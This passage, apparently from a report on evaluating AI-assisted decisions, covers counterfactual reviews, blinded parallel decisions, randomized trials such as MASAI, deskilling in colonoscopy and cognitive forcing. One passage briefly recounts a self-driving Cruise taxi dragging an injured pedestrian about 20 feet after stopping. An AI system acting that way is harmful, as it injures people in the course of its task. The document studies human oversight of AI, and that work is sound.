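No organization appears to have published results from such reviews of AI-assisted decisions. Vaile's *Counterfactual Reasoning in AI*, a consultant's advice to company boards, has a similar name but is about what changes in the data or oversight would have prevented a failure. It reports no results either. The case for counterfactual reviews therefore rests on evidence from related methods, most of them older than today's AI.

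### Relatives in the army, hospitals and project planning

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s. Before then, umpires decided who had won a training battle, judging an assault by factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Afterwards, the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on their errors, and they often resented the lecture, according to Morrison and Meliza's *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (1999).

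The new method depended on better records. Soldiers wore numbered helmets and scored a hit by reading an opponent's number through a telescope on their rifle and reporting it. Afterwards a trainer from outside the unit led them through what had happened, why, and how to improve. The version of this review described in *army seizing chance to learn* (2023) starts with what the group set out to do, and Army guidelines reserve about half the time for what to do next.

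After-action reviews seem to work well in training. Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 79th percentile. But trainees can soon try a similar task again and see how they do, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. In a counterfactual review, reviewers also have to work out what someone would have decided without AI, rather than explain something that happened.

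An experiment with Israeli soldiers gives some reason to review successes too. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied 98 soldiers learning to navigate across country from memory. After every exercise, each soldier reviewed it with a commander for about 15 minutes. One company discussed only what had gone wrong, and the other also discussed what had gone right. Scores improved faster in the second company, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers had to assign the methods by company rather than by soldier, so some other difference between the companies could explain the result.

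Hospitals have held morbidity and mortality conferences, in which doctors discuss deaths and complications, since the early 20th century. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) found no definitive evidence that the meetings achieve their aims, partly because nobody can separate their effect on patients from the effects of everything else a hospital does. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of conferences held by whole surgical teams, and none of the studies had a control group.

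Each week, the surgeons at de Vos's hospital in Leiden now discuss every patient discharged in the past week, including those who recovered without trouble, and everyone scheduled for the next. De Vos and colleagues believe this gives staff a truer sense of how often things go wrong, though they don't report a test of it.

In a premortem, a project team imagines before making a decision that its plan has already failed, then works backwards to the causes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007, drawing on a 1989 experiment in which people gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when they were told that it was certain to have happened. But longer explanations aren't necessarily better, and a team that assumes a failure can also invent causes for it.

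### Reviewing a refused loan

Suppose a lender's AI summarizes each loan application and recommends approval or refusal, and a reviewer makes the final decision. A self-employed electrician applies for an $18,000 loan to buy a van. The AI's summary says the electrician's income fell by a third in the past year, and the AI recommends refusal. The reviewer refuses the loan and gives "falling income" as the reason.

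At the end of the quarter, a coordinator from outside the lending team draws 60 decisions at random for review and adds ten that led to complaints. The coordinator counts the two groups separately so that the complaints don't skew the overall results. The electrician never complained, so this case is in the review only because it was drawn at random.

The coordinator then restores the file to its state on the day of the decision. They must remove anything that arrived later, such as news that another bank made the loan, and put back anything the reviewer could have consulted, including the lending rules in force at the time. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a medical course with a similar safeguard, in which neither the students nor the teachers discussing a case know its details in advance.

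Next, the coordinator hides the AI's summary and recommendation, the final decision and the reviewer's notes. This is difficult because other details in the file can still reveal them. In a trial of prostate-cancer screening, a committee had to determine the causes of men's deaths without knowing which men belonged to the screening group. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death* reports that even the timing and order of a man's tests gave clues. When the organizers tightened the rules for writing up cases, the share of men whose group the committee couldn't determine rose from 33% to 45% in the screening group and from 30% to 48% in the control group. The committee still guessed in the other cases, but its guesses no longer distinguished the two groups.

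In the electrician's file, a question in an email about a drop in income might reveal what the AI recommended. The coordinator can check for such leaks by having people guess the recommendation and give their reasons. A correct guess doesn't prove there was a leak, because the facts of the case may support the same recommendation.

Two underwriters who had no part in the original decision now read the file separately, and each writes down a decision and the reasons for it. Both notice that the electrician earned nothing for four months while recovering from surgery, then earned the usual $5,000 a month for the next eight, and both approve the loan.

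The coordinator only then reveals the AI's output and the original decision. The AI's figure was accurate but misleading, because it compared yearly totals of $60,000 and $40,000. The original reviewer joins the discussion and admits not checking the monthly figures. In another case, the reviewer might have known something important that wasn't in the file, such as a remark the applicant made by phone.

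The group can then classify the case.

| | The decision made with AI was good | The decision made with AI was bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Underwriters without AI decided the same** | AI probably made no difference | Probably an error people would have made anyway |
| **Underwriters without AI decided differently** | Probable counterfactual hit | Probable counterfactual miss |

The lender will never learn whether the electrician would have repaid, so it has to judge the refusal by the information and rules it had at the time. Under those rules, reviewers should ignore a temporary absence from work once income has been back to normal for six months. The refusal was therefore a bad decision and probably a counterfactual miss. Without that rule, approval and refusal might both have been defensible. In that case, the group should record that the AI probably changed the decision, without classifying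 the decision as good or bad.

Finally, someone has to fix the problem. The manager responsible for the AI agrees to a date by which its summaries will show monthly income, and the coordinator looks for other applicants whom the lender refused because their yearly income had fallen. It is also useful to ask, as Vaile advises boards to do, which other AI systems in the organization have the same gap.

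De Vos and colleagues warn against conclusions such as "be more careful next time" and suggest writing down who will do what, how and when. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) lists retraining and revised procedures among the actions that can follow a review. Without such follow-up, the same lesson may keep coming up. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a project that had already stumbled twice and realized that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

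Each underwriter should answer these questions in writing before seeing the AI's output:

1. Which facts in the file matter most?
2. What would you decide, and how confident are you?
3. What is the best argument for deciding otherwise?
4. What else would you have wanted to know?

After the reveal, the group answers the rest together:

5. Where do the decisions or the reasons differ?
6. Did the AI point out something that the underwriters missed, or leave out something that they found?
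7. Was the original decision sound, given what the reviewer could have known?
8. What will change, who will change it, and when will someone check?

Two readings of 70 cases, at 12 minutes a file, take 28 hours a quarter. The group can meet to discuss only the cases where somebody disagreed with the original decision, plus a few where nobody did, since everyone may have made the same mistake.

### Why misses attract more attention than hits

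Reviews that begin with a complaint or an accident will find counterfactual misses and almost no hits. In *When is using AI the rational choice*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) of MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, show how much this imbalance can matter to people deciding whether to use AI.

Their opening example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison in which its taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ones. About a week later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. A human driver would probably not have done that. California suspended the company's permits, and about a year later General Motors stopped funding the taxis. The accident may not be the whole explanation, because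 California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

Lehner and Yeo calculate the value of using an AI as

Σ p × U + Σ p × d × C,

where p is the probability of each combination of truth, decision with AI and decision without it. U is the value of the outcome itself, d is the chance that someone discovers the AI's role, and C is the extra credit or blame that follows. The first sum covers all cases. The second covers only those in which the AI changed the decision.

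They illustrate this with invented figures for a clinic that uses AI to look for cancer. The table converts their probabilities to counts for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer.

| What the AI changed | Patients | Chance of discovery | Credit or blame for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 25 | 1% | +5 | +1 |
| Cancer missed | 10 | 80% | −30 | −240 |
| False alarm raised | 70 | 10% | −2 | −14 |
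| False alarm avoided | 90 | 1% | +5 | +5 |

The AI produces 115 hits and 80 misses, and the clinic overlooks 40 cancers instead of 55. If only outcomes count, the AI raises the value to the clinic from 180 to 400. But a missed cancer usually leads to an inquiry, which may conclude that the doctor would have found it without the AI, while nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Credit and blame together subtract 248, which leaves the clinic with 152. This is less than the 180 it would have without the AI, even though more patients would then have their cancers overlooked.

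That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, since using the AI would be worthwhile for the clinic if the blame for a missed cancer were 26 instead of 30. "Rational" here means rational for whoever takes the blame. A clinic that rejected the AI for this reason would leave 15 more cancers undetected in every 1,000 patients.

A counterfactual review of random cases could reduce the imbalance, because it would find hits as readily as misses. With Lehner and Yeo's figures, reviewing a random 8% of patients would add enough credit to make the AI worthwhile for the clinic, even after counting the extra misses found. But most of that credit would come from avoided false alarms, and if each of those earned one point instead of five, even reviewing every patient wouldn't be enough. Random reviews would still give managers a fairer picture of the AI, but they might not outweigh one highly publicized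 mistake.

How people use an AI also affects how many misses it can cause. Lehner and Yeo simulated a clinic that accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident and otherwise left the decision to the doctor. When they changed the rule so that doctors ignored every all-clear from the AI, the AI could no longer cause a missed cancer. The benefit to patients fell from 0.078 to 0.066 on their scale, still well above the roughly 0.04 from always following the AI. The loss from blame fell to about zero.

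When an AI replaces an older algorithm, people can check what the older algorithm would have recommended instead of having to imagine it. Lehner and Yeo discuss COMPAS, a program that US courts and parole boards use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. If a better program replaced it, journalists could look up what COMPAS would have recommended for anyone who committed a serious crime after release. They would find crimes the new program failed to predict, but not the ones it predicted correctly, because people kept in prison have no chance to commit them. If parole boards saw both programs' recommendations, they would release some people against the new program's advice, and any crimes those people committed would reveal some of the mistakes it could have prevented.

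### Reconstructing a decision that nobody made

When the alternative to using AI is a person's own judgment, there is no record of what that judgment would have been. A reviewer who has seen an AI's recommendation can't forget it and decide again, so Lehner and Yeo consider it impractical to collect judgments with and without the AI from the same person. The procedure instead uses other people, who are shown neither the AI's output nor what happened next.

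Hiding what happened next matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A related problem, outcome bias, is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, measured both biases in 191 Dutch doctors. The doctors read descriptions of emergency care that differed only in whether the outcome was good, bad or not stated.

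In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who didn't know the outcome rated the care as adequate, compared with 44% of those who knew it was bad. Doctors who knew about the bad outcome also put its probability at 32%, compared with 15% among the others. Years of experience made no difference.

A good outcome can also hide poor care. In a chest-pain case that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor care, 8% of doctors who didn't know the outcome called the care adequate, compared with 24% of those who knew the patient did well. The outcome had no detectable effect in a headache case with excellent care. Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating all cases, whatever their outcome, because a hospital that investigates only bad outcomes misses poor care that ended well.

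Hindsight can be especially unfair to an AI. An expert who learns that an AI was wrong may feel sure they would have been right, even if most experts would have made the same mistake. Lehner and Yeo expect such experts to overestimate how many misses an AI causes and underestimate its hits. They mention a malpractice case over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The defence's experts testified that nobody could have seen it without already knowing where it was, but the plaintiff won more than $800,000.

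Hiding the outcome keeps it from biasing the underwriters' decisions, but the group may need to know it when they later discuss whether the original decision was good. It helps to write down a verdict on the reasoning before revealing the outcome. Underwriters also can't forget general news. If a large local employer has closed since the loan decision, its workers will seem riskier than they did at the time.

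Hiding the AI's output addresses a different problem, anchoring. Asking the original reviewers whether they would have decided the same way without the AI would take much less effort, but the estate-agent study mentioned earlier, by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), shows why their answers could be unreliable. The listing price swayed agents as much as students, yet the agents insisted that they had relied on the property's features, the neighborhood and their professional judgment, as Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*.

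*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study, found a smaller but still large effect on professionals. Its anchoring index was 67% for agents and 86% for students. This index is normally the gap between people's estimates divided by the gap between the prices they were shown. By that definition, two listing prices $30,000 apart would produce valuations about $20,000 apart among agents and $26,000 apart among students.

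Telling people about an influence afterwards doesn't necessarily remove it. Requarth describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on controversial subjects with an AI that suggested biased wording. Their opinions shifted towards the AI's bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. Likewise, a loan reviewer who later learns that the AI's summary was misleading may still feel that the applicant was a poor risk.

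Using uninvolved underwriters avoids that problem but creates others. They may know the area or the type of business less well than the original reviewer, and may be bolder because no real money is at stake. If they work with the same AI every day, they may also have learned to weigh evidence as it does. Their decisions would then match those made with the AI, and the AI would wrongly appear to have made no difference.

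A small organization may have nobody uninvolved to ask. Its best option is then probably an exercise called "consider the opposite", in which people list reasons why their judgment, or the figure that influenced it, could be wrong. In the loan case, the original reviewer would have to argue for approval, perhaps by looking for evidence that the fall in income was temporary. The underwriters do the same with their own decisions when they answer the third question in the list above.

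The evidence for this exercise is only moderately encouraging. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) summarizes earlier research in which considering the opposite reduced anchoring but left much of it in place. Giving people a new and more relevant starting figure also helped only partly. Warnings were less effective, and software developers who had been warned were still strongly affected by an arbitrary suggestion that a job would take two months. Considering the opposite is worth adding to a review, but it can't replace hiding the AI's output. It also has the same weakness as the premortem, since someone who must argue that an AI was wrong may come up with faults it doesn't have.

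Even in a perfectly hidden review, underwriters can disagree for ordinary reasons. Suppose 60% of the lender's underwriters would approve the electrician's loan without AI and 40% would refuse it. Two underwriters chosen at random would both approve it 36% of the time, and the lender would then blame the AI for a refusal that the original reviewer might well have made alone. Five underwriters would all approve it only 8% of the time, so a larger panel is worth the cost when a case could lead to an expensive change or to blame for an employee.

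Counting disagreements across many cases doesn't solve this. Suppose that each underwriter working alone would refuse any given application for a certain type of loan 90% of the time, and that the AI persuades reviewers to refuse every one. Two underwriters without AI would disagree with each other in 18% of cases, but each would disagree with the AI-assisted decisions in only 10%. The AI would have changed one decision in ten while making the lender look more consistent.

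A counterfactual review is therefore more useful for learning how an AI misleads people, as with the yearly income figure, than for measuring how many decisions the AI changes. An organization needs to make some live decisions without AI to measure that.

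## Making real decisions without AI for comparison

Every case has two potential outcomes, one if a reviewer decides it with AI and one if a reviewer decides it without. Let Y₁ be 1 if the decision with AI would be right and 0 if it would be wrong, and let Y₀ be the same for the decision without AI. The AI's effect on the case is

Y₁ − Y₀,

which is 1 for a counterfactual hit, −1 for a counterfactual miss and 0 if the AI makes no difference to whether the decision is right. An organization normally decides each case once, so it sees only one of the two outcomes. Instead of reconstructing the other afterwards, it can have people make some live decisions without AI.

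Comparing cases that reviewers chose to decide with AI and without it can mislead, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Suppose a lender's reviewers get 95% of simple cases and 70% of complicated ones right, whether or not they use AI. If simple cases make up 80% of those they decide with AI and 20% of the rest, they will be right 90% of the time with AI and 75% without it. The AI will seem to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points even though it has no effect. Comparing the months before and after the lender adopted AI can also mislead, because the applicants, staff or lending rules may have changed too.

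Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so the difference in their results estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀. Deciding the same case both ways removes differences between cases altogether. Other comparisons estimate the average effect only if the organization can rule out or correct for all other differences between the groups.

### Two people decide the same case

In a blind parallel decision, one reviewer decides a case with AI as usual, and another decides it without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's answer. This keeps the second reviewer from anchoring on the AI's output. If both decide before anyone knows the result, hindsight can't influence them either. The lender should randomly choose who works with AI on each case, so that the better reviewers don't all end up on one side. It also shouldn't tell reviewers which cases a colleague is also deciding,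 since they might take more care over those.

Suppose the lender's reviewers must judge whether each applicant's stated income is genuine, and two people decide 200 cases this way. They agree on 170 and disagree on 30. The lender calls the employers in those 30 cases and finds that the AI-assisted decision was right in 18 and the blind one in 12. It can ignore the other 170 when calculating the difference, because two people who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are both right or both wrong. If it did check them, the full results might look like this:

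| | Blind decision right | Blind decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted decision right** | 160 | 18 |
| **AI-assisted decision wrong** | 12 | 10 |

The net gain from AI is (18 − 12)/200, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired decisions like these, asks whether the 30 disagreements split more unevenly than chance would explain. Its statistic is

(18 − 12)²/(18 + 12) = 1.2,

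well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the AI helped and harmed equally often, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would still occur about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the net gain runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8, so the lender can't yet tell whether the AI helps.

The lender can still learn from the 12 counterfactual misses. If the AI misread the same kind of payslip in five of them, the lender can fix that without knowing the AI's average effect. Some of the 12 may only show that one reviewer was less careful than the other, which is a reason to check the AI's output in each case. Such differences between reviewers add to the hits as well as the misses, so they cancel out on average in the net gain if reviewers are assigned at random.

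The main drawback is the time it takes to make each decision a second time. At 12 minutes each, 200 blind decisions take 40 hours, and the lender would need about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 3 points. Many breast-screening programs, including Germany's, already have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, but *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening programs are short of radiologists.

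A screening program with two readers can add AI and still have both readers make their initial decisions without it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which both radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

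The conference also deals with the main ethical problem of parallel decisions, which is that it would be wrong to record a disagreement for research and do nothing about it. If the blind reader sees a possible tumor and the AI-assisted reader doesn't, someone has to resolve the disagreement before the patient gets an all-clear. A second decision would also be unacceptable if waiting for it delayed urgent treatment.

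### Chance decides which cases get AI

The lender could instead have its software send a random share of cases to reviewers with the AI's output hidden. Random assignment removes the bias that arises when reviewers choose which cases to use AI for. The lender should compare the groups as the software assigned them, even if a reviewer manages to see the hidden output, because leaving out those cases would let reviewers' choices affect the comparison again.

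Nobody has to decide a case twice, and the lender can compare total profit or losses per application without judging whether any single decision was right. With parallel decisions, only one of two conflicting answers can take effect, so the lender never sees how the other would have turned out.

Comparing separate groups of cases requires a larger sample than using parallel cases. If reviewers are right 89% of the time with AI and 86% without, as in the table, the lender needs about 1,900 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it measures accuracy, it has to establish the right answer in all 3,800. With 1,300 parallel cases, it would have to establish the right answer only for the roughly 195 disagreements.

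Random assignment also can't identify the counterfactual misses. A gain of 3 percentage points could come from 18 hits and 12 misses in every 200 cases, or from 6 hits and no misses. An organization that mainly wants to know how its AI misleads people should therefore use parallel decisions.

Assigning cases at random is easiest to justify when informed people disagree about whether the AI helps. It becomes unethical once there is strong evidence that either group, with or without AI, will suffer serious and avoidable harm. A lender whose AI only saves time should worry less about random assignment, because the applicants assigned to a person working alone lose little.

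### The AI is off for a period

Switching the AI off for a whole team prevents reviewers from peeking at its output or asking a colleague who can see it. It also shows how the team copes without it, including how fast the backlog grows. But if the lender turns the AI off every August, differences between August and the rest of the year could be mistaken for effects of the AI. Choosing the days at random avoids this.

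Four Polish clinics did something similar in a trial of AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) explain that the date of the examination determined whether AI was used, and that the AI processor switched on or off automatically. They considered this ethically acceptable because colonoscopies with and without AI are both part of routine care.

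Whole days give less information than the number of cases suggests, because cases handled on the same day tend to have things in common, such as a tired team. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases a day and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases on the same day. With 50 cases a day and a correlation of just 0.02, the lender needs almost twice as many cases. It should also count every case that arrives on a day without AI, even if a reviewer puts it aside until the AI is back, since people may well postpone the hardest ones.

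Turning off an AI can be dangerous if people have come to depend on it. A hospital shouldn't disable a check that stops lethal doses just to find out how often doctors would prescribe them. It could instead hide the AI's treatment suggestions and leave that check running, or test doctors on simulated patients.

### What a large randomized trial found

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden shows that random assignment can establish a lot but can require many participants. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software sent most examinations to one radiologist and those with the highest risk to two. It also marked suspicious areas.

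With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the final results, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

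That difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could show that it raised the rate by no more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. Screening with AI did catch a significantly larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

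The trial is strong evidence that AI-supported screening can find more cancers with less work. It is weaker evidence that women will live longer, because it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. For every 10,000 women, AI support found about 14 more cancers, but only about two fewer interval cancers followed. The next screening round might have caught the others at a later stage, or some of them may be overdiagnosed.

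Even a trial this large was too small to settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. If the true rates matched those observed, researchers would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bank that worries about one disastrous error in 10,000 decisions faces the same problem, and will usually learn more from planting errors or studying individual misses than from comparing decisions made with and without AI.

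An average gain can also hide cancers that radiologists miss because of the AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Its findings are compatible with MASAI's results, since AI can prevent more misses than it causes.

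MASAI also makes some further experiments harder to defend. Having two radiologists read each mammogram without AI is still an accepted standard, but it would be hard to justify assigning women to a single radiologist without AI just to get a cleaner comparison.

### The baseline can change

The decisions people make without AI today may not show what they could do before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the Polish clinics, which introduced AI at the end of 2021. Of these, 795 took place in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

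In the same later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI. That is about 3 points above their unaided rate at the time, which suggests that AI helped, but about 3 points below their rate before AI, which suggests that detection fell even with AI's help. Neither of these smaller differences is statistically significant, but they show how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. An organization should therefore measure its accuracy before it introduces AI, because it can't measure that baseline later.

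Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated AI's benefits because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this suggestion is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

After AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined which patients had it, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after, so the fall may have other causes. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is a more serious concern. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795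 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on the time spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou notes can strongly affect detection.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. That would still be bad for patients, but it would need a remedy other than retraining.

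In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the result isn't a reason to abandon AI. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can focus on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

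A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Mori was also senior author on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

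| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so they don't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

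Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once the AI is gone. A three-year Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well, because its doctors also worked with and without AI throughout. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers say that their detection held up "without evidence of deskilling", though they also urge caution. Improvement over the three years could have hidden a loss there too. Together, these studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill is unlikely in colonoscopy, but a smaller or temporary one remains plausible.

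### Keeping skills and a fallback

In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators of industrial plants control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. Her reason was that taking over when something has gone wrong demands more skill than normal running.

The same idea appears in current advice on AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their task without AI and rotate between working with and without it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to audit performance with and without AI separately.

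However, unaided work alone may not be enough. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, 47% of the colonoscopies in the study were still done without it, a far larger share than most organizations would set aside for practice. If the fall in detection was real, that unaided work didn't prevent it. AI-free practice probably also needs feedback, so that people find out what they missed and have a reason to concentrate. No study described here has tested how much practice is enough.

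A lender could use the same cases for practice and measurement. Suppose it randomly assigns 5% of its 2,000 monthly cases to be decided without AI. Ten reviewers would each get about ten a month, and if AI normally saves four minutes a case, the extra work would total less than seven hours a month. After a year, the lender would know its reviewers' unaided accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, if it had established the right answers. It could then clearly detect a fall from 86% to 80% from one year to the next. Telling each reviewer the right answers would also make the exercise useful as training.

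Not every old skill is worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because newer techniques can handle many of those complications. This is a fair warning against keeping a skill out of habit, but it applies less to a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because the value of the review depends on the reviewer's skill at deciding without AI.

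New employees present a harder problem, since they may never acquire the skill. *The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026), an opinion article, describes organizations in which newcomers learn to use the tools but not to do the analysis, while the people who can do it retire. The article doesn't measure how common this is. Even so, having trainees decide some cases before they see the AI's answer is an easy precaution, and their mistakes would show what they still need to learn.

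A fallback also requires enough people. If a case takes 8 minutes with AI and 12 without, a fully occupied team can handle only two-thirds of its usual work during an outage, even if nobody has lost any skill. The organization should decide in advance which cases can wait, and an occasional day without AI would show whether that plan works.

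## Changing how and when reviewers see AI output

Most of the methods described so far measure how well people check an AI. An organization can also try to improve how they check, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. Experts often recommend such changes, but researchers have tested only some of them, and the best-known one failed in a recent medical trial.

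### Answering before the AI does

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's has to look at the evidence first, and may then notice if the AI's answer contradicts that evidence. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

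The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its advice immediately with an explanation, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence figure when it was low. Of the three forcing designs, one had people answer before seeing the advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

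| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice, though they would have done much better on those questions with no AI. It didn't improve overall accuracy, which suggests people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the averages, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI was right.

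The experiment is weaker evidence for answering first in particular, because the main results combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly. Forcing also did not benefit everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

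There is little evidence for the common claim that people dislike cognitive forcing. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their trust in the AI and their wish to use it often were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people who liked and trusted the system more performed worse when it was wrong. This may be partly because trusting people are more likely to follow bad advice whatever the design.

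### Doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested having participants answer before seeing the AI's output, while the AI got steadily worse. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors) each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

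Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recording. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each recording with the visual display of a different one, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

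Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten, where the AI was always wrong. Each case had only two possible answers, so participants accepted 42% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by tossing a coin. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right in 52% of the last ten cases, while those who saw it first were right in 65%.

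That gap doesn't prove that answering first did harm. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks but did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. For the last block, the reported averages and spreads give a wide 95% confidence interval, from 2 points better to 27 points worse for those who answered first. Any benefit when the AI was failing completely was therefore probably very small.

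The accuracy of participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's recommendation, stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. From the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

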